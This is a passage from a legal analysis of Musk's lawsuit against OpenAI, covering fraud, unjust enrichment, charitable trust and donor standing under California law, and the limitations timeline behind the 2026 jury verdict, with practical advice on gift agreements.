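The three-year limit for fraud starts when the claimant discovers the fraud, or learns enough that a reasonable person would investigate. Employees can also bring fraud claims. *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), a leading California case on promissory fraud, concerned a man whom a company had recruited.

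A claimant can prove constructive fraud without showing that the other party intended to deceive her. She must show that they had a fiduciary or confidential relationship, in which the other party had a duty to act loyally or not to take advantage of her trust. She must also show that the other party breached that duty through an act, omission or concealment, that she relied on that conduct, and that it harmed her.

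Constructive fraud is difficult for an ordinary donor to prove, because giving money to a charity does not usually create the kind of relationship the claim requires. Musk argued that his charitable trust created one. Gonzalez Rogers let his constructive fraud claim go forward because the trust claim was going forward, so it could not have succeeded if he failed to prove the trust.

### Unjust enrichment

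To win a claim for unjust enrichment, the claimant must prove that the defendant received a benefit and unjustly kept it at the claimant's expense. The claim focuses on that benefit rather than on what the defendant said. California courts usually treat it as a quasi-contract claim, in which the law imposes a duty to repay even though the parties never made a contract. The defendant must normally have obtained the benefit through mistake, fraud, coercion or a request.

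OpenAI objected that Musk had never expected payment for his contributions. According to the January 2026 ruling, the requirement to have expected payment applies to people who provide services, and Musk's claim did not concern services. This removes one obstacle for donors, but they must still explain why it would be unjust for the charity to keep the money, and disappointment is not enough. Musk alleged that OpenAI had not honoured an implied agreement with him. A donor without a promise, agreement or restriction to cite would have little basis for a claim.

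The defendant must also have received the benefit from the claimant. Microsoft made large gains from its investment in OpenAI, but Musk had given Microsoft nothing directly, so Gonzalez Rogers rejected his separate unjust enrichment claim against it.

Unjust enrichment also had the shortest deadline of the claims that went to trial. Musk sued OpenAI on 5 August 2024. Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026) explains that the unjust enrichment claim would be too late if, before 5 August 2022, he knew or should have known that he could bring it. For the charitable trust claim, that date was 5 August 2021.

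### Why relying on a promise does not create a trust

Promissory estoppel and fraud depend on what someone said and how the hearer responded, while a charitable trust depends on the terms of the gift. Piedmont Exedra reports that Gonzalez Rogers illustrated this for the jury with a gift to a hospital. A donor who gives money for research on a particular disease creates a trust, but a donor who gives it to the hospital for general purposes does not.

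Suppose Ellen relied heavily on the director's letter when she gave money to the lab, but sent the money with a signed form describing it as general support. A court could treat the letter as part of the terms of her gift, but the form would count against her. Her gift may well not have created a trust, so her better claim is promissory estoppel.

Tom wrote on his own form that the lab could spend his money only on research that it would publish, and the lab accepted the gift on that basis. His gift probably created a trust, even though he expected the lab to abandon its mission and nothing the director told him influenced his decision. If the lab spends his money on secret commercial research, he can complain that it broke the terms of the gift, but not that it deceived him.

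A charity cannot turn an unrestricted gift into a trust by reassuring the donor after it has the money. But a later assurance may persuade her to give more, or not to object when she otherwise would have, and a reliance claim can cover those decisions. OpenAI pointed out that Altman and Brockman reassured Musk in late 2017 and early 2018, after he had made most of his donations. In the January 2026 ruling, Gonzalez Rogers held that this timing might affect his damages or the time limit for suing, but did not defeat his fraud claim.

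A person who relied on a promise usually seeks compensation for her own loss. A charitable trust instead protects the purpose of the gift, which gives a court more reason to control what the charity does next. In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for an injunction to stop OpenAI's restructuring. But she said that if his donations had created a trust, "the balance of equities would certainly tip toward plaintiffs", according to Fortune.

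### How Musk's 26 claims were narrowed

Musk's November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims. Gonzalez Rogers moved some of them, mostly about competition, to a later phase of the case. She dismissed many of the others in 2025, often for reasons that would not apply to every donor.

In her May 2025 order, Gonzalez Rogers rejected the claim for breach of an express contract because she did not accept that emails from 2015 to 2019 amounted to one. She dismissed a claim about good faith because it duplicated another contract claim, and racketeering claims because Musk had not adequately described a pattern of racketeering or a distinct injury. She allowed him to rewrite these, but none of them reached summary judgment, the stage at which a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. She also dismissed a claim that Microsoft had helped with the alleged fraud, because by Musk's own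 account the false promises ended in early 2019 and Microsoft did nothing that could have assisted OpenAI's move towards profit until that July.

Musk also brought a false advertising claim under California law, based on OpenAI's public statements. It failed because he could not show that he had relied on them. According to his complaint, he agreed to fund the project in June 2015, six months before OpenAI published its announcement, and he helped write the announcement. A stranger who donated after reading the announcement in 2016 would not have had that problem, but would still have had to show that it was misleading and that advertising law covered it.

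Three further claims were derivative, meaning that Musk brought them on behalf of the OpenAI nonprofit to recover money for it. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed them because Musk had no standing to sue for the nonprofit.

Musk himself gave up another claim, for breach of an implied contract, which is an agreement shown by the parties' conduct instead of their words. The May order had left this claim in place, but Gonzalez Rogers required him to choose between it and unjust enrichment, and on 9 October 2025 he chose unjust enrichment. He may have preferred it because of the remedy. Damages for breach of contract normally cover what the claimant lost, whereas an award for unjust enrichment can be based on what the defendant gained. By January 2026 Musk was seeking more than $100 billion from the nonprofit, according to OpenAI (2026), thousands of times what he had donated.

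Musk conceded that without the contract claim, he could not maintain his claim that Microsoft had interfered with his contract. OpenAI also argued that by dropping the contract claim, he had confirmed that he had no contractual interest in the donated money, and so no standing on that basis. Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless found that he had standing.

In January 2026 the judge allowed four claims against OpenAI to go to trial: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. She also kept a claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach of duty.

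Musk dropped both fraud claims before the trial began. On 7 April, in Law360's *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026), he still listed fraud among the wrongs "at the heart of this case", but he stopped seeking money for himself and asked for OpenAI's alleged gains to go to the nonprofit. OpenAI objected that this was in effect a derivative claim. Two weeks later he agreed to drop the fraud claims and promised not to seek an award for himself, his AI company xAI or any fund he controlled, according to MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers approved the change on 24 April, the Friday before jury selection, according to Mekelburg and Burnson's *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (2026).

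Musk said he wanted to simplify the trial and focus on the claims most closely related to OpenAI's charitable mission. Money probably mattered too. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026) points out that once he stopped seeking compensation, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that he could not obtain punitive damages, which punish the wrongdoer and can greatly increase a fraud award. He therefore had little left to gain from the fraud claims. To win them, he would also have had to prove that he had believed Altman and Brockman, and OpenAI was ready to use his own testimony about his suspicions against him.

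The jury heard the two remaining claims against OpenAI and the one against Microsoft. On 18 May 2026 it found that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not have to decide whether Altman and Brockman had defrauded Musk, because he had withdrawn the fraud claims.

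## Whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust

The jury ruled only on the lawsuit's timing, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), so neither the jury nor Gonzalez Rogers decided whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust.

She did rule on the claim twice before the trial. In March 2025 she decided whether to halt OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, and in January 2026 she decided whether Musk had enough evidence to put the claim to a jury. Together, the rulings address most of the obstacles a disappointed donor would face.

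### The three elements

In the January ruling on FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers took the elements of a charitable trust from *City of Palm Springs v. Living Desert Reserve*, a California appeal decision of 1999:

1. The settlor, meaning the person who creates a trust by giving the property, showed an intention to create one.
2. There is property for the trust to hold.
3. The purpose is charitable.

A settlor does not have to use the word "trust", but must do more than hope that the charity will spend the money well.

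Musk's cash, about $38 million, clearly counted as property. He also based his claim on the time, advice, reputation and contacts he had given OpenAI. OpenAI replied that a trust can hold only property, so these contributions could not support the claim. Musk had also donated Tesla cars for four employees he named. OpenAI pointed out that those four had received the cars as bonuses, so it had done what he asked. OpenAI's argument about time and reputation seems correct. Someone who lends his reputation to a new lab because he believes in its mission may rely on that mission as much as any donor, but trust law does not protect his contribution.

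The parties did not dispute that Musk's gifts were charitable, but they disagreed about whether his purpose was specific enough to create a charitable trust. Under section 28 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, another of the American Law Institute's summaries of the law, charitable purposes include advancing knowledge and anything else that benefits the community.

### Specific and general purposes

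According to a comment on section 28, a gift creates a trust only if it is for a specific purpose, a distinction the judge later explained to the jury. OpenAI said that Musk's gifts were for its general purposes. Musk said he gave them on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit.

OpenAI's best argument was that these terms merely repeated its own public commitments. The Connecticut Supreme Court observed in *Derblom v. Archdiocese of Hartford* (2023) that every gift to a charity is subject to the purposes in the charity's governing documents. If a donor could create a trust by endorsing those purposes, almost every gift would create one, and the distinction in section 28 would disappear.

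OpenAI also cited *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County* (1953), in which the California Supreme Court treated all the assets of a charitable corporation as held in trust for the purposes in its articles. Such a trust comes from the corporation's own articles rather than a donor's instructions, and the attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcing it. OpenAI could therefore accept that it had to use its assets for its mission and still deny that Musk had created a separate trust.

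Gonzalez Rogers answered in January 2026 that no case required a donor to add conditions when his purpose already matched the charity's. She noted that a gift to a research hospital for medical research creates a trust, even though the hospital does medical research anyway. She thought the same was true of a gift to an open source nonprofit on condition that it remain one.

Her comparison answers only part of OpenAI's argument. A research hospital also treats patients and trains doctors, so a donor who gives money for research stops the hospital from spending it on those activities. In 2016 OpenAI did almost nothing besides AI research, so a donor who gave it money for that purpose barely restricted how it could use the money. Musk's case therefore depended on whether his two terms restricted OpenAI more than its certificate of incorporation already did.

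This put Musk in a difficult position. The 2015 certificate said that OpenAI would "seek to" open source its technology "when applicable", and did not prevent it from owning a for-profit company. If his terms meant no more than that, they were hard to distinguish from OpenAI's general purposes. If they meant that OpenAI must always publish its code, or must never build a business, they were specific enough, but he needed evidence that he had made this clear to OpenAI when he gave the money.

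At the trial, Musk described his purpose more broadly, as the safe development of open source AI for humanity's benefit and not for anyone's enrichment. But the judge's example of a specific enough purpose had narrowed, from "medical research" in January to research "on a particular disease" in the jury instruction that Piedmont Exedra quotes. A juror who took that example literally might well have concluded that Musk's purpose was too general.

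### Evidence of conditions without a gift agreement

Musk had no letter like the one Ellen received from the lab's director. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Gonzalez Rogers found that no contract or gift document existed. Musk relied on emails and on his own X posts from 2023 and 2024, years after his last donation.

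The early emails show that the founders had a common purpose. In June 2015 Altman sent Musk a plan that included making the lab a nonprofit, and Musk replied, "Agree on all." In March 2016 Brockman described the organization's altruistic aims, and Musk answered, "Sounds good." A month later Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI to ensure that no single company or person controlled AI. But in these messages the founders didn't specify how OpenAI had to use Musk's money, or what would happen to that money if OpenAI changed.

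Of the emails, Musk's September 2017 threat to stop funding OpenAI reads most like a condition, but it concerned money he had not yet given. OpenAI says he had already stopped his quarterly payments that August, so a condition imposed in September could have covered little except the office rent he kept paying.

In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers called the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's claim that there was no evidence it had sought Musk's donations on these terms. But she noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself, and she described his chance of success as a "toss-up". She therefore refused a preliminary injunction, an exceptional order for which a claimant must normally show that he is likely to win, and offered an early trial of the claim instead. She did not decide whether a trust existed.

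The judge was unsure whether there was a trust at all, but some commentators made more of her order than it supports. *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* (Meyer, 2025) also identified the existence of a trust as the question that would decide the case. In *What the headlines miss about the latest decision*, however, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that she was unsure only about Musk's standing, his right to bring the claim, and would otherwise have thought an injunction justified. A reply on *A judge has ruled that on the merits Musk is probably correct* correctly pointed to a footnote in which she accepted his standing for the purposes of that motion. The distinction between standing and the existence of a trust matters because the attorney general could have overcome a problem with Musk's standing by suing in his place, but nobody can enforce a trust that a donor never created. Joseph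 Grundfest of Stanford Law School was more careful in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), saying that there "might well be a charitable trust" but that the judge needed more evidence.

OpenAI returned to the question in October 2025, citing its tax filings and audited accounts. Charities must report gifts that donors have restricted, and OpenAI had reported none. It said that Musk had access to the filings and never objected. The filings are useful evidence of how OpenAI understood the gifts at the time, but they do little to settle the question. Under the Internal Revenue Service's instructions, a restriction counts only if it is more specific than the broad limits in a charity's own articles. An accountant who thought that Musk had only endorsed the articles would therefore have reported no restriction, and the parties disputed whether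 Musk had done more than that.

In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk's own testimony and the documents raised a genuine dispute about whether he had attached the two terms. At that stage a judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the party resisting the motion, here Musk, and may not choose between two believable accounts. She therefore left the question of purpose for trial and made no finding on whether OpenAI had broken any terms.

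Musk's trial testimony helped OpenAI on this point. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026), he acknowledged that no contract set the terms of his donation and said he gave based on his understanding of the founding mission and his review of the corporate charter. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he told the court. This testimony describes reliance well and would support a moral complaint, but it is weak evidence of a trust, because a donor who simply relies on the charter adds no restriction to the charity's general purposes.

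OpenAI also argued at trial that it had spent Musk's donations years before he sued, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Once a gift has been spent on salaries and computing, no money remains to be held in trust. The donor has to argue that the trust extends to what the money helped to build, which is much easier if she has said so in writing.

### Whether a donor can enforce a trust

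A donor who proves that she created a trust may still have no right to enforce it. For a long time California left enforcement almost entirely to the attorney general, partly to protect charities from harassing lawsuits. *A Charitable Catch-22*, a law journal article, argues that this arrangement is weak because the attorney general's office has too many other duties and too little money to make charitable gifts a priority.

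The California Supreme Court relaxed the rule in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (Traynor, 1964), in which some trustees of an osteopathic college sued the others over a plan to turn the college into a conventional medical school. The court allowed the suit because the trustees who sued had a "sufficient special interest" in the charity. Traynor also remarked that donors who direct their gifts to certain charitable purposes have an interest in the trust, but this did not bind later courts because no donor was suing.

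OpenAI relied on another passage in the same opinion. It says anyone who objects to the use of trust property must be a trustee, a beneficiary or someone with a reversionary interest, meaning a right to get the property back in certain circumstances. Musk had expressly disclaimed any such right.

In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (Vogel, 2005), the California Court of Appeal considered a lawsuit brought by a donor. The foundation had given $1 million for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA's medical school, meant to support basic science, and UCLA had accepted its conditions. If UCLA failed to meet them, the money would go to the medical school of another University of California campus. The foundation complained that UCLA had not appointed anyone qualified. The court rejected UCLA's argument that only the attorney general could sue.

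Gonzalez Rogers treated this case as strong support for Musk, but it supports him less directly than her ruling suggests. As Nonprofit Law Blog's *Donor Standing to Sue to Enforce Terms of Donation* explains, the court held that the gift was a contract subject to a condition, not a charitable trust. It added, as a fallback, that the donor could have sued even if the gift had created a trust. Musk had no contract, so he had to rely on the fallback. OpenAI argued that even this applied only to donors who could get their money back, and two federal district courts had read the case that way. Gonzalez Rogers answered persuasively that UCLA's donor could not get its money back either, since the money would have passed to another medical school.

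The other main dispute concerned two editions of the Restatement of Trusts. They give opposite answers:

| Edition | Who may sue to enforce a charitable trust |
|---|---|
| Second (1959), section 391 | The attorney general, a co-trustee, or a person with a special interest, but not the settlor |
| Third (2012), section 94 | The attorney general, a co-trustee or successor trustee, a person with a special interest, or the settlor |

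*Holt* had relied on the Second Restatement. OpenAI argued that no California case had adopted the change in favour of settlors, and that a federal court must apply state law as it stands, without predicting how it will develop. Gonzalez Rogers replied that California courts treat the Third Restatement as the updated version of the Second and do not adopt it one phrase at a time. Her main authorities included a 2022 appeal decision about Narcotics Anonymous that described section 94 as an update. OpenAI had already objected that this decision concerned possible beneficiaries and did not discuss settlors.

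She held that Musk had standing as a settlor and also through a special interest, since he had kept a right to advise on his donations and there was some evidence that he had attached conditions. The two grounds overlap, because she followed the Third Restatement in treating every settlor as having a special interest. Her conclusion is a reasonable reading of where California law is heading, and it helps donors who relied on a charity's word. A comment on section 94 justifies standing partly by society's interest in honouring the "reasonable expectations of settlors and the donor public". But she cited no California decision applying the new wording to a settlor, so another court could disagree.

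In a footnote she added a third ground, section 5142 of the California Corporations Code. It lets certain people sue to "enjoin, correct, obtain damages for" or otherwise remedy a breach of charitable trust (quoted in a filing by Musk's lawyers, on Law360). They include the charity's current directors and officers, anyone with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets, and a private person whom the attorney general has authorized to sue. The attorney general had refused to authorize Musk. OpenAI argued that the section covers only charities incorporated in California, and that it was incorporated in Delaware. Gonzalez Rogers thought it enough that OpenAI had its headquarters and built up its charitable assets in California, and she found that Musk had an "arguable quasi-contractual interest". This seems the weakest of her three grounds, since a quasi-contract is not on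 the list and Musk had given up his contract claim three months earlier.

### Money that passed through other charities

All of Musk's cash donations reached OpenAI through intermediaries. At first, as OpenAI had told him to, he paid YC.org, the nonprofit arm of Y Combinator, a start-up investor that Altman then ran. YC.org was OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives tax-deductible gifts for a project still waiting for its own tax exemption. After OpenAI obtained its exemption, Musk gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity.

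A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor pays into it, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which charities should receive the money. The sponsor owns the money and may refuse a recommendation, although nobody identified a case in which Vanguard, Fidelity or YC.org refused one of Musk's.

OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore given up any legal interest in the money before OpenAI received it. Its main authority was *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 decision by the federal appeals court for the western states. Philip Pinkert had a donor-advised fund at Schwab and complained that its fees were too high and reduced the amount he could direct to charities. The court held that he had no standing under Article III of the US Constitution, which requires an injury to a legally protected interest. Pinkert could advise on investments and grants,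 but he never had a right to advise on the money that paid the fees, so Schwab had taken nothing from him.

OpenAI argued that Musk's position was weaker than Pinkert's because he was suing a charity one step further away. It said that no court had ever let someone who gave through such a fund sue the final recipient for breach of trust. Gonzalez Rogers thought the extra step helped Musk. Pinkert had complained about how his sponsor ran the fund, whereas Musk had used his right to advise, the sponsors had followed his advice, and he was complaining about what the recipient did afterward. She also noted that the trial court in *Pinkert* had distinguished that dispute from one over a restricted gift. She added that if giving through an intermediary always removed standing, donors could no longer enforce a large share of charitable trusts.

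She was right that *Pinkert* does not decide the question, but she did not answer two related arguments from OpenAI as fully. A settlor creates a trust by transferring property. Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org owned the property OpenAI received, so OpenAI argued that they were the settlors, if anyone was. It also argued that Musk had no power to make these charities impose conditions on their grants, and that there was no evidence they had imposed any. Her ruling treats Musk as the settlor without explaining how terms he had discussed with Altman came to apply to money the charities owned.

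Suppose Ellen pays $100,000 into a donor-advised fund and emails the lab to say that her money is only for research it will publish. The lab agrees. The fund then sends the lab a cheque and describes it in a letter as an unrestricted grant. Under Gonzalez Rogers's approach, Ellen can sue because she chose the lab and the fund did as she asked. It is less clear that she can prove a trust, because the fund legally owned the money and gave it without conditions. She may still have a claim for promissory estoppel, because the lab made her a promise and that claim does not depend on who owned the money.

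### A donor with a seat on the board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. This was nearly as much as all of Musk's cash donations together. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant was for general support, so under the rule in section 28 it would probably not have created a trust.

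The board seat gave Open Philanthropy a different kind of protection. OpenAI's directors could see its plans early and vote on changes to its certificate, and under section 5142 a serving director can sue over a breach of charitable trust without proving that a particular gift was restricted. But each director has only one vote and must use it in the charity's interest, not the donor's. Karnofsky was on the board when OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019 and removed the open source clause in 2020. He could vote on both changes but could not block either alone.

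As co-chair of the board, Musk once had the same kind of influence, but he gave it up when he left in February 2018. OpenAI cited California authority that a former director has no standing under section 5142. After leaving, he had to depend on the terms of his gifts.

### What a careful donor would write down

The usual way to bind a charity is a gift agreement, as Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* points out. If Ellen wanted her $100,000 to pay only for open, nonprofit research, she should get the lab to sign one before she paid. With OpenAI she would also have needed a board resolution, because its bylaws gave it full discretion over gifts unless the board decided otherwise. The disputes in Musk's case suggest what the agreement should contain:

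1. **A purpose that a stranger could check.** "Research whose code the lab publishes within a year" is better than "open AI for the benefit of humanity".
2. **A statement that this is a restriction.** The lab should agree to record it as one in its accounts and tax filings, so that nobody can later describe the gift as general support.
3. **Limits on transfers.** A term requiring the lab only to remain a nonprofit might not stop it from moving its technology into a company, as OpenAI did, so Ellen should also cover whatever her money helps to create.
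4. **Another recipient.** If the lab breaks the terms, what is left should go to a named charity, as in the UCLA case. Ellen could ask for the money back instead, but that might cost her the tax deduction.
5. **A right to enforce the terms.** The comments on section 94 recognize that a donor who expressly keeps a power to control or advise the trustee has a special interest, so Ellen would depend less on how California treats settlors in general.
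6. **The same terms from any intermediary.** If a donor-advised fund will not put them in its grant letter, she should give the money directly.

A donor could also pay in instalments. Musk had the most influence over OpenAI while he could still withhold the next payment, whereas a donor who has paid everything at once has to go to court.

Charities have good reasons to resist some of these terms, since research often changes direction. Stanford University's *Other Support Conditions of Gift Letter* (2025), a template for research gifts, provides that a proposal sent to the donor describes possible work and does not commit the university to a particular line of inquiry or result. It also allows a university official, in some circumstances, to redirect the money to similar or related work. Ellen could accept that flexibility about the research and still insist on fixed terms about publication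 and ownership. If the lab refused those too, she would find out before paying.

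## What Musk was told, when he knew, and why he lost

Before the jury could consider the terms of Musk's gifts, it had to decide when he knew, or should have known, that OpenAI was departing from them. The evidence on that question was largely the same as the evidence that he relied on OpenAI's word. This made his case harder, because the more clearly OpenAI had promised him to remain a nonprofit, the more its March 2019 announcement of a for-profit company should have alarmed him.

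Most of the dated evidence comes from Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling, available on FindLaw. She set out facts that neither side disputed, though the two sides disagreed about what those facts meant. The sums below are approximate, and those for 2018 and 2019 assume that Musk paid OpenAI's rent at an even rate.

| Date | Event | Given by then | What Musk could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
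| September 2017 | Musk threatens to stop funding OpenAI, and Altman and Brockman reassure him | $25 million to $28 million | The others were considering a for-profit affiliate |
| November 2017 | Brockman writes privately that he and Sutskever want a for-profit | Almost the same | Nothing about the notes |
| February 2018 | Musk proposes attaching OpenAI to Tesla, then leaves the board | $28 million | Donations would not pay for AGI |
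| August 2018 | Altman sends him the proposed terms of OpenAI LP | $30 million | OpenAI was planning a for-profit company |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces OpenAI LP | $32 million | The company existed and would pay capped returns |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and complains about Microsoft in public | $38 million | Microsoft had an exclusive licence to an OpenAI model |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion | $38 million | The business had become very large |

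### What the founders told him and what Brockman wrote

In 2015 Altman asked Musk by text message for $30 million over five years. Musk answered that they had to discuss governance first, because he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely, according to Law360. Musk's answer reads more like a worry than a condition on his gifts, though his lawyers presented it as a condition. It is still good evidence of reliance, because Musk asked about the structure before he gave any money and Altman reassured him.

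By 2017 the founders were arguing about how to raise much more money and whether Musk would have "unilateral control" of any for-profit company they created. On 20 September Musk told the others either to do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would give no more money until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was "a fool" giving free money to a start-up. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman told Musk through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and sat on OpenAI's board, that he would "like to continue" with it.

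Brockman knew that they had told Musk only what they preferred, when he had asked for a commitment. On 6 November, after he and Sutskever had shown Musk some ways to raise more in donations, he wrote in his private notes that they "truly want the b-corp", meaning a benefit corporation. He wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected a nasty fight over any change. He thought Musk's story would "correctly" be that they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit, just without him, and that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Yet within days he wrote that it would be nice to be making billions, and that "maybe we should flip to a for profit".

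In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers held that a jury could read these notes as evidence that Brockman meant to deceive Musk. The notes could also show that Brockman was trying to avoid lying. When he reassured Musk again in January 2018, he said only that OpenAI would "try" its best to remain a nonprofit. But Brockman knew that Musk wanted the question settled, and let Musk go on believing that it more or less was. Brockman's word "correctly" is hard to explain away, and a note he did not expect Musk to read is better evidence of what he thought than anything he could say in court nine years later.

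Still, the notes prove less than Musk needed. They show that Brockman hid a wish and a half-formed plan. OpenAI did not announce a for-profit company for another 16 months, and the nonprofit controlled that company. Gonzalez Rogers quoted no comparable private notes by Altman. Musk had also made all his quarterly donations by the time of the concealment, so only his later rent payments, about a quarter of his total, can have depended on the assurances of late 2017. His earlier gifts rested on what Altman told him in 2015, and Brockman's 2017 notes are poor evidence of what anyone intended two years earlier.

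### What he learned after the quarrel

Musk's own plan for raising money was for OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", though he insisted that it remain a "philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's lawyers described this as a proposal to turn it into a for-profit. On 20 February 2018 Musk resigned from the board but agreed to keep donating and advising.

The witnesses disagreed about why Musk left. Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control, stopped the funding when they refused, tried to fold OpenAI into Tesla, and then left it to fail. According to OPB, Altman told the jury he felt Musk had "abandoned us, not come through on his promises", which was in effect a reliance complaint of Altman's own. Musk testified, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), that he left after his co-founders decided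 to start a for-profit and would not grant him a fair share of the equity. If that summary is accurate, his testimony damages his case, because it means he knew about the plan in early 2018 and objected partly to the size of his share.

On 31 August 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet summarizing the main terms for investing in OpenAI LP. Musk did not reply. On 6 March 2019 Altman sent him a draft of the public announcement, and he did not reply to that either. OpenAI published the announcement five days later. Musk then wrote to Altman about the press coverage, asking him to be explicit that "I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm of OpenAI". He plainly knew by then that the for-profit arm existed, and he went on paying OpenAI's rent for another 18 months.

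Altman had not told Musk everything. He wrote that investors were "clear that they should never expect a profit", which gave little idea of how much they might make. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman told Musk how the profit cap worked, or that OpenAI had moved almost all of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the new company. Musk called the public disclosures "bare bones" and the cap "illusory". A donor could have read the announcement and imagined a research charity with a fundraising arm, when the staff and technology had in fact moved to that arm. These omissions are the best argument that Musk discovered the problem late.

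Musk's account of when he knew becomes much harder to accept after September 2020. That month, after reports that Microsoft had exclusively licensed OpenAI's language model GPT-3, he wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He may not have known about the transfers of property and staff, but he believed that a commercial company had taken over the charity he had funded, which is close to the complaint he brought to court four years later.

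### Why he said 2023 was different

Musk said at trial that Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 investments had not troubled him, and that he realized what had happened only with the third, in 2023. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, called that deal a "horse of a different color", according to Piedmont Exedra. Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos.

This argument had some basis. The $10 billion deal was far larger than the earlier ones and gave Microsoft wider rights to the technology. In February 2022 Altman had also shared restructuring plans with Microsoft that aimed, in part, to remove the nonprofit from formal control, and nobody has suggested that Musk knew about them. Microsoft's returns were still limited after the 2023 investment, so Musk overstated the change when he argued, as Daily Journal reports, that the investment removed OpenAI's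 profit caps. But the limit rose each year and would more than double by 2028.

If 2023 was the turning point, Musk had to explain why he had accepted the for-profit company in 2019. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that Musk claimed OpenAI had promised to keep the company a "small adjunct" to the nonprofit. That would explain his silence in 2019, but it differs from the promises in the 2017 emails, where Altman and Brockman spoke of keeping the nonprofit structure and did not discuss how large a for-profit arm might grow. Molo also argued that Altman and his colleagues had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" since 2019, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). That argument describes the harm well but places it two years before the cutoff for Musk's trust claim, so it could help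 him only if he had no reason to find out about the harm.

### A donor deceived or a founder who objected late

Musk's lawyers presented him as a donor who asked the right question, was falsely reassured, and kept giving. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he was a founder who had wanted to run the company, failed to get control, and complained only after it succeeded without him.

Musk's testimony supports parts of both accounts. In a pre-trial deposition, he said he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled" and that the others' real goal was a "closed-source maximum-profit entity". He then stopped his quarterly donations. He also said he agreed to continue funding OpenAI once he understood that it would remain a nonprofit, open source company. Gonzalez Rogers was right to treat this as a real dispute in January 2026, because Musk could have suspected he was being deceived without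 knowing it, and then been reassured.

She had been less sympathetic at a hearing in February 2025, when she asked why Musk had put in tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. According to Fortune (2025), his lawyer Marc Toberoff said that Musk's relationship with Altman at the time was "built on trust", and the judge replied that it was "a lot of money" to give "on a handshake". Trust is a fair explanation for the early gifts, but it explains much less well why someone who thought his friends were swindling him still wouldn't ask for anything in writing.

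Musk could have preferred a company he controlled and still have sincerely insisted that OpenAI stay a charity if he couldn't have one. His ultimatum of September 2017 fits that view. But his wish for control suggests that the nonprofit form mattered to him partly because of who would run the alternative. A donor like Ellen, who gave because of the structure and never sought to run anything, would not have had to face this objection.

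OpenAI's lawyers went further after they won, and their accounts call for some caution. William Savitt told Litigation Daily that only Musk testified to false promises in 2017 and 2018, and that every other witness who addressed the point contradicted him. That may describe the testimony fairly, but it leaves out the emails in which Altman and Brockman reassured Musk, and Brockman's written admission that they had not been candid. Savitt also said outside the courthouse that Musk had been "sitting on" his claims to use them against a competitor. Musk had launched an AI company, xAI, about a year and a half before he sued, so the suspicion is reasonable, but the jury made no finding about his motives.

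Each account fits a different period. Until early 2018, Musk seems to have been a donor whose partners reassured him while at least one of them hoped to do the opposite of what they had told him. By March 2019 at the latest, he could apparently see what was happening and let it continue. By the same rough estimate of the rent, he paid only about $5 million between the September 2017 assurances and the announcement of OpenAI LP. If someone deceived him in those months, he has a real grievance, but a far smaller one than his lawsuit claimed.

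### How long he had to sue

A statute of limitations sets how long a person has to bring a claim. Musk had three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. In California, the period normally starts when the last thing needed for the claim has happened, such as the breach or the resulting loss. Under the discovery rule, it starts only when the claimant discovers the claim or has reason to.

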